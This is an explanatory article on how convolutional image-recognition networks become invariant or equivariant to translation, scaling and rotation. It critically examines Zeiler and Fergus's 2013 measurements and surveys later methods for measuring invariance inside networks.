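# Invariance of learned image features to translation, scaling and rotation

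## What does it mean for an image feature to be invariant?

An image feature is invariant to a transformation, such as a shift, a change of size or a rotation, if it stays the same when the picture is transformed that way. Features are numbers that an image-recognition network computes from the pixel values of a picture to predict what the picture shows. Early features register edges and textures, and later ones register parts of objects or whole objects. The network learns these features from labelled examples, often more than a million. It needs some invariance somewhere, because moving a cat a few pixels to the left doesn't change what the picture shows. Studies since 2013 have usually found that trained networks are more invariant to shifts and resizing than to rotation.

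### The parts of a network

Most of the research concerns convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained on 1.3 million photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* is typical of its period. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of 7 by 7 learned weights for every colour. At a given position, the network multiplies each pixel under the filter by the weight that covers it and adds up the products to get the filter's response. The filter then moves two pixels, a step called the stride, and the same weights produce the next response. The responses of one filter, laid out by position, make up a channel (many authors say "feature map"), so 96 filters give 96 channels.

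Each response next passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Pooling then replaces neighbouring responses with their maximum or average. Zeiler and Fergus took the maximum in 3 by 3 windows, again with a stride of two, which left 96 grids of 55 by 55.

Four more convolutional layers follow, with filters that run over the channels of the layer below instead of over pixels. A unit (one response at one position) in a high layer therefore depends on a much larger part of the picture than a unit in the first layer. That part is its receptive field. For example, with two stacked layers of 2-by-2 filters, one output depends on four responses in the layer below and, through them, on nine pixels (*Convolutions for Images*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning).

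The last convolutional layer in Zeiler and Fergus's network ends in 256 channels, each 6 by 6. The network writes these out as one list of 9,216 numbers and passes it to two fully connected layers. In these layers, every output has its own weight for every input, so they can treat each position differently. A final step, the softmax, turns the results into one probability per class, adding up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the label. A layer's feature vector is the list of all its responses to one image.

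Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the images with their labels unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus used crops and left-right mirror images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them using attention, a learned weighting of each patch against the others, instead of convolution. Convolutional networks and vision transformers both remain in use, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*.

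### Equivariance, with invariance as a special case

Write x for an image, g for a transformation and f(x) for the features of x. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call f equivariant to g if there is a map M_g such that, at least approximately,

f(gx) = M_g f(x) for every image x.

We can therefore compute the features of the transformed picture from those of the original, without going back to the pixels. Invariance is the case where M_g is the identity map, so f(gx) = f(x).

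Any f that loses no information satisfies the literal definition of equivariance, because M_g can consist of reconstructing the image from its features, transforming it and computing the features again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore require M_g to be simple, for instance linear, and the same for all images. Quiroga (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, uses the term same-equivariance for the case in which the features undergo the same transformation as the image, as when a quarter turn of the image rotates the grid of responses by a quarter turn.

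A single row of eight pixels, (0,0,0,1,1,1,0,0), can illustrate all this. It shows a bright bar on a dark ground. The filter subtracts each pixel's value from that of its right neighbour. Seven of the eight pixels have a right neighbour, so there are seven responses.

| Row of pixels | After the filter | After the ReLU | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 −1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
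| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 (one place right) | 0 0 0 1 0 0 −1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 (three places left) | 0 0 −1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 (no bar) | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the −1 at the falling edge and leaves a single 1 at the rising edge. When the bar moves one place to the right, so does the 1. The channel is therefore equivariant, with M_g a shift by one place. The maximum over all places is 1 both times, so it is invariant. This invariance fails in the third row of the table. The whole bar is still in the picture, but its rising edge is now at the border, where there is no pixel to subtract, so the response is gone.

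Away from the image borders, shifting an image shifts the responses of any filter by the same amount. Cohen and Welling (2016) give a short proof in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. For an image f and a filter ψ, the response at position x is the sum over all pixels y of f(y)ψ(y − x). Shifting the image by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). After renaming the summation variable, the new response at x is the sum of f(y)ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the old response at position x − t. The responses have therefore moved by t and are otherwise unchanged.

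Taking the maximum over a whole channel, as in the last column of the table, is global pooling. Pooling over small windows gives something weaker. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* moves a single response of 1 along a row and pools it in separate blocks of 2 by 2. From the first column to the second the pooled output stays the same, since both columns belong to one block. One more step and the output jumps to the next cell. The textbook's word for this is tolerance to small shifts, as opposed to invariance. (Coarse sampling also brings in aliasing, a distortion of fine detail.)

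The same feature is not invariant to rotation. The row (0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1) has only a rising edge. Rotating it by 180 degrees makes the edge fall, so the filter gives −1, the ReLU sets that to zero, and the maximum drops from 1 to 0. The same thing happens in two dimensions, where the textbook's edge filter responds clearly to vertical stripes but gives exactly zero everywhere when the stripes are horizontal. Cohen and Welling state that, in general, filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, and then rotating the responses. Unless the filter is symmetric under that rotation, this amounts to applying a different filter to the original image.

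In the one-row case, adding a second filter, "self minus right neighbour", solves this. The two maxima are (1,0) for the rising edge and (0,1) for the falling one. Neither channel is invariant to the reversal, but the pair is equivariant, with M_g swapping the two values. Cohen and Welling make this point about ordinary networks, where a stack of channels can be equivariant to rotation if the network has learned rotated copies of the same filter, even though no single channel is. The larger of the two maxima is 1 for both edges, so it is invariant but cannot distinguish a rising edge from a falling one.

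### Selectivity

A feature that returns 1 for every image is invariant to translation, scaling, rotation and every other transformation, but it is useless because it carries no information about the image. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, use this constant function to motivate a second requirement, selectivity. They call a representation invariant if two images that are transformed versions of each other always get the same features. They call it selective if two images get the same features only when one is a transformed version of the other.

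This requirement applies to a whole representation, and no single edge filter could meet it. A looser, more practical requirement for a single unit is that it responds to some patterns and not to others. The maximum in the table meets this requirement, though only modestly, since it is 1 for the bar and 0 for the uniform row. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) builds the looser requirement into its invariance score, which compares how often a unit is active on transformed versions of its preferred input with how often it is active in general, so a unit doesn't score higher by always being active.

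The main benefit of a representation that is both invariant and selective is that a learner needs fewer examples. Anselmi and colleagues consider an object that fits in a window of k by k pixels and may appear anywhere in an image of p by p pixels. A linear learner needs (p/k)² times fewer examples if its input always shows the object centred. For a 28-pixel object in a 224-pixel image, that is 64 times fewer.

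Too much invariance can discard information that a task needs. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a digit classifier that is completely invariant to rotation cannot tell them apart. *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* (2017) uses a similar example to argue that features should be invariant to transformations that preserve the class and equivariant to those that change it. Cohen and Welling object that, even when the label should not change, invariant features do not reveal whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. If a network kept only the maximum of each of its eye, nose and mouth channels, a face and a jumble of its parts could give the same three numbers.

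Recent evidence suggests that the objection matters in practice. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built a convolutional network whose features come in four orientations, so that a quarter turn of the picture just permutes the four sets. They trained two versions from scratch, one whose classifier received all four sets in order and one whose classifier received a summary that quarter turns do not change. Both had the same number of parameters, but the version that kept the orientations was more accurate by an average of 4.97 percentage points over nine datasets. The gap was almost 11 points on SUN397, a collection of photographed scenes, and 0.6 points on PCam, a collection of tissue slides where orientation has no meaning. This is roughly what one would expect if the invariant summary discards which way up the picture is, which is useful to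 know in a photograph of a street.

### One channel, a whole layer, the label

"The network is invariant to shifts" can mean several things. It may mean that the label stays the same, which is a fairly weak property, since the probability of "cat" can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the label as long as every other class is lower. It may mean that a layer's entire feature vector stays the same. This is much stronger, because everything the network computes from that layer, including the label, must also stay the same. The label, however, can stay the same even when every layer beneath it changes. A single channel may also be invariant when the layer as a whole is not.

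The number of invariant channels in the first layer of AlexNet does not indicate how well the network labels flipped images. AlexNet is the convolutional network that set the record on the ImageNet recognition benchmark in 2012. When Lenc and Vedaldi tested it, its first guess was wrong on 43% of unaltered photographs, 44% after a left-right flip and 75% after an upside-down flip. Yet of the 96 channels in its first layer, they counted 52 as approximately invariant to the left-right flip and 53 to the upside-down flip.

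The first layer as a whole is equivariant to the upside-down flip. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a linear M_g to its output to compensate for the flip, the error returned to 43%. So the output still contained all the information, but the later layers could not use it without this correction.

The error rates are averages, so 43% against 44% does not guarantee that the same photographs got the same labels. The count of invariant channels also uses a special definition. Lenc and Vedaldi first move a channel's grid of responses to match the flipped picture, and call the channel invariant if it then needs almost no correction from the other channels. This is closer to what Quiroga calls same-equivariance. Under the plain definition, a channel that responds at the cat's ear is not invariant to a flip, because the response moves with the ear to the other side of the picture.

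### Exact and interpolated transformations

The definitions assume that the transformed image gx exists, but on a pixel grid it often exists only approximately. Some transformations are exact. Shifting an image by a whole number of pixels moves each pixel value to a new grid position without changing it, although some values leave or enter at the border. Rotating a square image by a quarter turn about its centre moves every pixel exactly onto a grid position, and none leave or enter. Mirror flips are also exact. Hölzl and colleagues restricted their study to quarter turns for this reason. *Learning to Convolve* (2019) also relies on this exactness, using learned filters for angles below 90° and exact rotated copies for the rest.

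Rotating the picture by 45° moves the pixel one step to the right of the centre to a point 0.71 of a step across and 0.71 of a step up or down, where the grid has no position. Software has to interpolate, estimating the new pixel values from nearby old ones, and this usually blurs fine detail. A shift by half a pixel also needs interpolation, because the pixels land between grid positions. Rotation also pushes the corners of the picture outside the frame and leaves empty areas inside it that have to be filled.

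Turning a photograph by 45° also blurs it and leaves corners to be filled, so if the features change, part of the change may come from the blur or the filled corners. Lenc and Vedaldi found that intermediate angles between 0° and 90° were slightly harder to compensate for than the ends of the range, and they suspected interpolation and borders. Quarter turns avoid interpolation because they map the pixel grid exactly onto itself, but an ordinary convolution is still not equivariant to them. Resizing always alters more than the scale, because no enlargement or reduction maps the grid one-to-one onto itself. A smaller copy has too few pixels for all the original detail, and a larger one has pixels for which the original holds no value.

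## What did Zeiler and Fergus measure in 2013?

Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs by varying amounts and measured how much a trained network's features changed. Features in the first layer changed sharply even under small transformations, while those in the seventh layer changed more gradually. The probability of the correct label was stable under shifts and enlargement but generally not under rotation. The experiment takes up one paragraph and one figure of a paper that is mostly about the deconvnet, a method for projecting a feature's response back to the pixels that caused it.

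### The network and the measurements

The network has eight layers, counting the softmax output as the last.

| Layer | Filters | Output | Numbers in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolution and pooling | 96, of 7 by 7 | 96 channels of 55 by 55 | 290,400 |
| 2, convolution and pooling | 256, of 5 by 5 | 256 channels of 13 by 13 | 43,264 |
| 3, convolution | 384, of 3 by 3 | 384 channels of 13 by 13 | 64,896 |
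| 4, convolution | 384, of 3 by 3 | 384 channels of 13 by 13 | 64,896 |
| 5, convolution and pooling | 256, of 3 by 3 | 256 channels of 6 by 6 | 9,216 |
| 6, fully connected | none | a plain list | 4,096 |
| 7, fully connected | none | a plain list | 4,096 |
| 8, softmax | none | one probability per class | 1,000 |

The network follows AlexNet's design, but its first layer has filters smaller than AlexNet's 11 by 11 pixels and a stride of two pixels instead of four. Training took 70 passes over the photographs and about 12 days on one graphics card. After training, the network's top prediction was wrong on 38.4% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

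The five test photographs show a lawn mower, a Shih-Tzu (a small dog), an African crocodile, an African grey parrot and an entertainment centre, which is a cabinet for a television. For each photograph x and transformation g, Zeiler and Fergus computed the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors,

d(g) = ‖f(gx) − f(x)‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, entry by entry. The distance is zero if the layer's whole feature vector is invariant to g. They plotted it for layer 1 and for layer 7, with one curve per photograph. A third plot gives the probability of the correct label.

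### The results

Fergus, in *Introduction to Convolutional Networks*, a set of lecture slides, shows the same plots at a readable size. The axes have these ranges:

| Transformation | Range | Top of the distance axis, layer 1 | Top of the distance axis, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift | −60 to 60 pixels | 10 | 0.8 |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.8 times the original size | 12 | 0.7 |
| Rotation | 0° to about 350° | 15 | 1.4 |

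Zeiler and Fergus found that small transformations have a "dramatic" effect on layer 1 and a smaller effect on layer 7. They call the layer 7 effect "quasi-linear" for shifts and scaling, meaning that doubling the shift roughly doubles the distance. They do not apply that term to rotation.

The network's output was stable under shifts and scaling, but generally not under rotation. Zeiler and Fergus make an exception for objects with rotational symmetry, such as the entertainment centre. This exception is weak evidence about the network. If a picture looks the same after a half turn, the rotated picture gx is nearly equal to the original x, so any function of the pixels gives nearly the same result for both. A cabinet with a rectangular front looks the same after a turn of 180° but not 45°, so symmetry alone could not keep the probability high at every angle.

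The output can stay stable while the layer 7 features drift steadily, because the softmax output changes very little as long as one class is far ahead. With only two classes, a lead of 6 in the scores that enter the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.998. The probability is still 0.95 when the lead shrinks to 3, but it drops to 0.5 when the lead reaches 0. Features that change at a constant rate can therefore produce an output that barely moves at first and then falls quickly.

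### Why the first layer changes so much

Suppose an edge in the image excites one unit of a first-layer channel with strength a and leaves the neighbouring unit at zero, giving responses (a, 0). A small shift moves the edge to the neighbouring unit, and the responses become (0, a). The Euclidean distance between the two pairs is √(a² + a²) = a√2. The channel is equivariant because its response moved exactly with the edge, but the distance includes both the drop at the first unit and the rise at the second.

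No larger distance is possible here. After the ReLU no response is negative, and two lists of non-negative numbers whose squares each add up to a² are at most a√2 apart. They are exactly that far apart when no unit is active in both. Moving an edge by one position therefore changes the feature vector as much as replacing the edge with an unrelated pattern that excites some other channel equally strongly, and moving it ten positions changes the vector no further.

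If max-pooling combines the two units, the pooled response is *a* before and after the shift, so the distance is 0. In the slides, Fergus lists two roles for pooling, invariance to small transformations and larger receptive fields. But the pooling windows in layer 1 cover only 3 by 3 responses. The filters and the pooling each have a stride of two, so neighbouring outputs of the layer lie four pixels apart in the picture. A shift of 60 pixels therefore moves an edge across 15 of the 55 rows.

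Responses in a real network often cover more than one unit, which makes the change less abrupt. The next table compares a response of 1 in a single unit with one that covers three neighbouring units with strengths 1, 2 and 1.

| Shift in positions | Distance, single response | Distance, broad response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 3.46 |

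Broader responses take more steps to reach their maximum distance. The single response reaches it at the first step and the broad one at the third.

Layer 7 has no grid of positions, as Zeiler (2014) notes about another experiment in the doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. Shifting the object therefore can't move a response from one place to another, and can only change how strongly each of the 4,096 units responds. If these strengths vary smoothly with the object's position, the distance between the feature vectors of the original and shifted images grows gradually.

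Rotation can produce the same jump of a√2 in layer 1 for a different reason. Once an edge has turned far enough, a different filter responds to it, so the activity moves from one channel to another. Max-pooling does not cancel this change because it combines positions only within each channel.

### Comparing distances between layers

The layer-7 axes end at roughly a tenth of the layer-1 values or less, but this difference means nothing by itself. Suppose we multiplied the finished network's weights into layer 7 by ten, along with the constant each unit there adds to its sum, and divided the weights into the softmax by ten. Because the ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged, every response in layer 7 would be ten times larger, and the output would stay the same for every picture. Distances in layer 7 would also grow tenfold, so the axis for shifts would have to end at 8 instead of 0.8.

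The choice of units does not affect the shape of a curve or the ratio of two distances in the same layer. The curves change abruptly in layer 1 and almost linearly in layer 7. This is a difference in shape, so this part of the finding holds, at least for these five pictures.

The axes also allow a rough estimate of the ratios. Plotting software usually ends an axis at the first tick mark above the highest curve. If it did so here, then in layer 1 the largest distance under rotation was at most 1.5 times the largest under scaling, and in layer 7 it was at least 1.7 times. Rotation would then stand out more in layer 7 than in layer 1, as one would expect if the layers in between had compensated for scaling better than for rotation. But part of the difference between the layers may come from the limit of a√2, which keeps all large distances in layer 1 close together.

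Zeiler and Fergus give no distances between photographs of different things, so their plots lack a control for selectivity. Even features that were the same for every image would have passed this test. A shift that changed a photograph's layer 7 features by 0.8 would be drastic if the lawn mower and the crocodile were only 0.8 apart in that layer, but minor if they were 8 apart.

Another experiment in their paper rules out that extreme case. They trained a linear classifier to recognize the objects in Caltech-101, an older collection of about a hundred kinds of object, using features from one layer at a time. It was right 44.8% of the time with layer 1 and 85.5% with layer 7. Layer 7 clearly separates objects, but these accuracies don't show whether a distance of 0.8 is large or small.

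The choice of layers also makes it hard to tell where invariance comes from. The network has four convolutional layers, two of them with pooling, and two fully connected layers between the output of layer 1 and that of layer 7. Either group could cause the gradual change in layer 7. The figure has no curves for layer 5, so it does not compare an early convolutional layer with a late one.

### Five pictures, one network, unequal transformations

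Five photographs are too few to estimate how often the output is stable in general. Even if the output had been stable on all five, and they had been chosen at random, the true share of stable photographs could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Zeiler and Fergus also do not explain how they chose the five.

They also tested only one network, which they trained on shifted images. The training crops came from the centre and corners of a 256-pixel square, so the network received the same photograph up to 16 pixels higher or lower than in the central crop. They did not train on rotated copies. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this training from that of the network's design.

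Mismatched ranges also weaken the comparison of rotation with translation and scaling. A 60-pixel shift moves every pixel by a little over a quarter of the image's height. A rotation by an angle θ about the centre moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). The midpoint of an edge of the image, where r is 112 pixels, therefore moves 60 pixels at about 31° and 224 pixels at 180°. Enlargement by 1.8 moves the same point outwards by 90 pixels.

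By this measure, most of the rotations were more severe than any translation or scaling tested, and the largest shift is better compared with a rotation of about 30° than with a half turn. Other measures are possible, since pixels near the centre hardly move under rotation, but some measure is needed because the plots have no common scale for the three transformations. In the thesis, Zeiler describes the same result a little differently, saying the output is stable "only slightly to rotation around the original upright orientation", which suggests some tolerance of small angles.

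Zeiler and Fergus also enlarged the pictures but never shrank them, and the published shifts are all vertical. A vertical shift leaves most of the responses to a long vertical edge where they were, so horizontal shifts could give different results, depending on the picture. The PDF of Zeiler's thesis contains axes for horizontal shifts of up to 60 pixels, although the caption covers only vertical ones. One of these axes, which judging by its size belongs to layer 7, ends at 0.4, half the value for vertical shifts. The network's features may have changed less under horizontal shifts, but Zeiler does not discuss this.

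Zeiler and Fergus do not describe how they filled the areas that a shift or a rotation leaves empty, so some of the measured change may come from the filling.

### Where the experiment was published

The figure and its paragraph are in the preprint of November 2013. Zeiler's thesis of January 2014 repeats them with the same five photographs and the same axes, but describes a different network, with 11 by 11 filters at a stride of four in the first layer and 512, 1,024 and 512 channels in layers 3 to 5. Because the axes match, both documents probably show the same curves. If so, only one of the two descriptions can be right, and it is unclear which. Both networks have eight layers, with the same two fully connected layers near the end, so the main objections apply either way.

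The version published under the same title at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014 omits both the figure and the paragraph without comment. Zeiler and Fergus keep only the general claim that invariance increases with depth, which they make in the discussion and in the caption to a figure of the image patches that most strongly activate each channel. The source for the finding about rotation is therefore the preprint or the thesis, not the conference paper. Fergus continued to use the plots in teaching slides that also cite work from 2018.

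## How can invariance be measured inside a network?

Researchers run the network on an image and on a transformed copy, then compare the two sets of features. The comparison depends on what they assume about M_g, the map from the original image's features to those of the transformed copy. Using a plain distance assumes that the features should not change. Other measures fit M_g to data, take it as known or avoid specifying it. None of these measures is reliable alone. Several fail on networks that are equivariant by construction, usually because one of their assumptions doesn't hold there.

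### Distance and cosine similarity

The Euclidean distance ‖f(gx) − f(x)‖, which Zeiler and Fergus plotted, is zero for an invariant layer, but its size depends on the scale of the layer's responses. Cosine similarity removes the scale. For two feature vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u·v is the sum of the products, entry by entry. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 if no unit is active in both.

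Both measures take M_g to be the identity, so neither distinguishes a response that moved from one that vanished. For example, reversing the row of pixels changes the maxima of the two edge filters from (1,0) to (0,1). The pair of maxima is perfectly equivariant, but the vectors before and after the reversal have a cosine similarity of 0 and a distance of √2.

Cosine similarity also depends on the average level of the responses. The vectors (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0) have a cosine of 0. Adding 1 to every entry gives (2,1,1,1) and (1,2,1,1), whose cosine is 0.86, although the patterns are no more alike than before. The Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each vector's mean, is −0.33 in both cases.

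In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) trained a 44-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and scored the invariance of each block of layers to a quarter turn. The blocks' mean activation had a correlation of 0.63 with their cosine scores, but only 0.11 with their Pearson scores. A cosine score that rises with depth may therefore reflect a rising average response rather than greater invariance. Pearson correlation has a smaller drawback, which is that it stays at 1 even if a transformation halves every response.

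### Firing rates and variances

Two measures add the control that Zeiler and Fergus's plots lack, a comparison with the responses to other images.

Goodfellow and colleagues count how often a unit "fires", meaning that its response exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each unit so that it fires on 1% of random inputs. They then take the inputs that excite the unit most, transform them slightly, and count how often it still fires. The score is

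S = L / G,

where L is the firing rate on the transformed copies and G is the rate on random inputs, here 0.01. A unit that fires on every transformed copy scores 100, and one that fires on them no more often than on random inputs scores 1. The threshold ignores strength, so a response can fall from ten times the threshold to just above it without lowering the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues computed this score with striped patterns and with video. They shifted the stripes by changing their phase and rotated them by changing their orientation. In the video test, the transformed copy was the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later, at 60 frames per second. For translation, the two tests gave similar results on 378 small networks. The results matched less closely for rotation. The researchers had turned the camera by hand, which added other movements, so the rotation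 score partly measures those.

Networks in which all units had learned nearly the same function scored very low, as they should. But a network trained without regularization (penalties that keep the weights simple) scored 25.88, while the best network scored 32.41. Networks trained this way tend to learn filters with very fine patterns instead of clean edge detectors, so a fairly high score does not guarantee a useful feature.

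Quiroga uses variances instead of a threshold. For a single unit, imagine a table with one row per image and one column per transformation, filled with the unit's responses. The transformation variance TV is the variance within each row, averaged over the rows. The sample variance SV is the variance within each column, averaged over the columns. Their ratio is the normalized variance:

NV = TV / SV.

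| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A, picture of a cat | 8 | 6 |
| Unit A, picture of a car | 2 | 0 |
| Unit B, picture of a cat | 8 | 0 |
| Unit B, picture of a car | 6 | 2 |

For unit A, each row has a variance of 2 and each column a variance of 18, so NV is 0.11. Rotating the picture changes this unit's response much less than replacing the cat with the car. Unit B has row variances of 32 and 8 and column variances of 2, so its NV is 10. Its response depends more on whether the picture is upright than on which object it shows. An exactly invariant unit has an NV of 0, and a value of 1 means that the transformation changes the response as much as a different image does. Both variances are zero for units that never respond, and Quiroga assigns these units a value of 1.

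For a whole channel, Quiroga averages TV and SV over all positions before dividing, because ratios at single positions can vary wildly. The measure still compares the same positions before and after the transformation, so a channel whose response moves along with the object counts as changed. A second version replaces the variances with average distances between pairs of responses. It suits units with several typical levels of response, such as one per class. With squared Euclidean distances the two versions agree, because the average squared distance between pairs is twice the variance.

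Nobody knows the true invariance of a trained network's units, so Quiroga validated NV indirectly, using networks trained on more strongly transformed images. These networks should be more invariant, at least near the output. As expected, their NV was lower, indicating more invariance, mostly in the fully connected layers. The Goodfellow score often indicated less invariance for the same networks.

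That comparison was not quite fair to the older score, because Quiroga's version of the formula averages the local rate L over all images, not only over those that excite the unit most. Under this version, a unit that fires on 1% of the upright images and on a completely different 1% of the turned ones would get the same score as an invariant unit. The original score may not have this flaw.

Quiroga also tried a standard significance test, the analysis of variance, which checks whether a unit's mean response differs between transformations. It classified almost every unit as not invariant. With thousands of images, even a tiny difference in the mean is statistically significant, so the test is of little use here.

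The normalized variance can be estimated from little data. Values computed from 24 images and 24 transformations were within 10.6% of those computed from 2,304 of each, and values from 385 of each were within 1.5%. Retraining a network from 30 different sets of random starting weights changed the average for each layer only slightly.

### Fitting the map M_g

Lenc and Vedaldi drop the assumption that features stay the same and estimate M_g from examples. They look for a matrix A and a vector b that minimize

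λR(A) + (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(gxᵢ), A f(xᵢ) + b ),

summed over n training images. Here ℓ measures the mismatch between the actual and the predicted features, R is a penalty that keeps A simple, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the error stays low on new images, the layer is equivariant with a linear M_g. If it is high, the layer may have lost the information, or the fit may have failed.

Fitting M_g can easily miss an exact solution, which makes an equivariant feature appear not to be equivariant. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on HOG, a hand-designed feature that counts edge directions in small cells of an image. Rotating a picture by 180° only reorders the HOG values, so an exact M_g exists. They fitted its roughly one million weights on 1,000 training images. Ordinary least squares missed the exact solution, as did a common variant that penalizes large weights. A method that allowed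 only five non-zero weights per output recovered it with zero error.

For convolutional networks, Lenc and Vedaldi use a transformation layer, which has far fewer weights. The layer first moves each response to the grid position nearest to where the transformation takes it. It then mixes the channels with a small set of learned filters, which are the same at every position. Lenc and Vedaldi insert this layer after the one they want to test, give the network transformed images, and train the new filters to restore the correct labels. This brought AlexNet's error on upside-down photographs back to 43%.

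They also trained maps to reproduce the features instead of the labels. From the third convolutional layer onwards, these maps had a smaller feature error but a larger classification error than the maps trained on labels. Features can therefore be close in distance and still work poorly for the layers above. When maps are trained on labels, however, the added filters could improve recognition in some way other than undoing the transformation, so a low classification error is slightly weaker evidence of equivariance.

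Lenc and Vedaldi also use M_g to count invariant channels. Each row of M_g lists the weights that predict one channel of the transformed picture from the original channels. They divide the length of the row by its length without the channel's own weight. If a channel's own weight is 0.9 and two others have 0.1 each, the ratio is 6.4. If its own weight is 0.1 and the others are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.01.

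They then replace the rows with the highest ratios with rows that copy the channel, up to a scale factor. The count is the largest number of rows they can replace before classification gets more than 5% worse. The count therefore depends on the 5% limit and on how much error the later layers tolerate. For the two edge filters, M_g is exact but has only zeros on its diagonal, so both ratios are 1 and neither filter is invariant.

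### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, take M_g as known and make the transformation infinitely small. For class probabilities M_g is the identity, and for a grid of responses it moves the grid in the same way as the picture. If g_t is a rotation by a small angle t, the Lie derivative is

Lf(x) = lim (t → 0) [ M_{g_t}⁻¹ f(g_t x) − f(x) ] / t.

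To calculate Lf(x) for rotation, researchers turn the picture x slightly, compute its features, turn the features back, subtract the features of the original picture and divide by the angle. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many pictures, divided by the number of outputs. It is 0 if small transformations cause no error, and larger values mean greater error.

A large rotation consists of many small ones, so a function with zero error on every possible image is equivariant to rotations of any size. Zero error on upright photographs alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a unit's response should stay constant as an object rotates, but is actually cos θ when the object is tilted by θ. The slope of the cosine is zero at θ = 0, so the error on upright pictures is zero, yet the response falls to zero after a quarter turn. A low LEE on ordinary photographs is therefore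 weak evidence of equivariance to large rotations. Gruver and colleagues describe the measure as only a proxy for equivariance to large transformations. They found similar trends with two other measures that shift images by up to 10 pixels, which is still a small shift.

Tests with tiny transformations detect aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for a pattern's finest detail and the detail shows up as a false, coarser pattern. If the picture shifts, the false pattern moves by the wrong distance, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Tests with whole-pixel shifts can miss this. A ReLU, for example, passes such a test perfectly because the shift only moves each value to a new position. It can still create detail too fine for the grid to represent, and the resulting error appears only with shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

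The Lie derivative also follows the chain rule of calculus, so Gruver and colleagues can split the error of a whole network into contributions from its layers:

L(network) = Σ Jᵢ Lfᵢ.

Here Lfᵢ is the error that layer i introduces, and Jᵢ describes how strongly the later layers pass it on to the output. Each layer's contribution is in units of the final output, so the scale of responses within a layer does not matter. Measures that test each layer with fractional shifts need normalization to make layers of different sizes comparable, and dividing by the number of features gave very different shares for the same layers than dividing by its square root. However, the layers' contributions in output units are vectors that can partly cancel, so their lengths may add up to more than the total error.

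### Matching channels

In an ordinary network, the response to a rotated edge often appears in another channel. Bruintjes and colleagues therefore search for a partner. They take channel c of the transformed picture, compare it with every channel of the original after transforming that channel's grid, and keep the best Pearson correlation:

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f(gx)_c , g·f(x)_c′ ).

A layer's score is the average over its channels, and it is 1 if every channel has an exact partner. A separate invariance score compares each channel only with itself.

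The scores were checked on two small networks with hand-made filters. In one, all filters were round Gaussian blobs, which should make every channel invariant to rotation. In the other, each blob had a corner cut out so that the filters were rotated copies of one another. Both networks had the expected scores.

The published formula compares f(gx)_c directly with f(x)_c. The blob network should fail that comparison, because a round filter's responses turn with the picture. It passed the first check, so the code probably turns the grid back before comparing. The "invariance" score would then measure what Quiroga calls same-equivariance.

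Taking the best of many correlations can also inflate the equivariance score. Two unrelated 7 by 7 grids of random noise typically have a correlation within about 0.14 of zero, but the best match among 256 such grids has a correlation of about 0.4. For 13 by 13 grids, the best match is about 0.2. If the search runs separately for each image, deeper layers could score higher just because their grids are smaller. Repeating the search with pairs of unrelated photographs would show how much of a score is due to chance.

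The search checks one partner channel at a time, so it captures only part of a rotated response that is spread over two channels. A fitted M_g could combine the two. The search also works only for transformations that map the pixel grid onto itself, such as quarter turns, as Bruintjes and colleagues acknowledge.

### Separating moved information from lost information

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) gives a layer separate scores for equivariance and invariance, without specifying the transformation. It treats each position in a grid as a variable and each channel of each image as one observation. For example, 32 images with 256 channels of 6 by 6 positions give 8,192 observations of 36 numbers each.

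After reducing these numbers to the main directions of variation, which account for 99% of the variance, they apply canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of positions in the original features and another in the transformed features that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way. With weights wᵢ and vᵢ and correlation ρᵢ for pair i, the scores over r pairs are

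S_equiv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ and S_inv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

If S_equiv and S_inv are both high, the information is still at the same positions. If S_equiv is high but S_inv is low, the information is preserved but has moved to different positions. If both are low, no linear relation between the grids remains.

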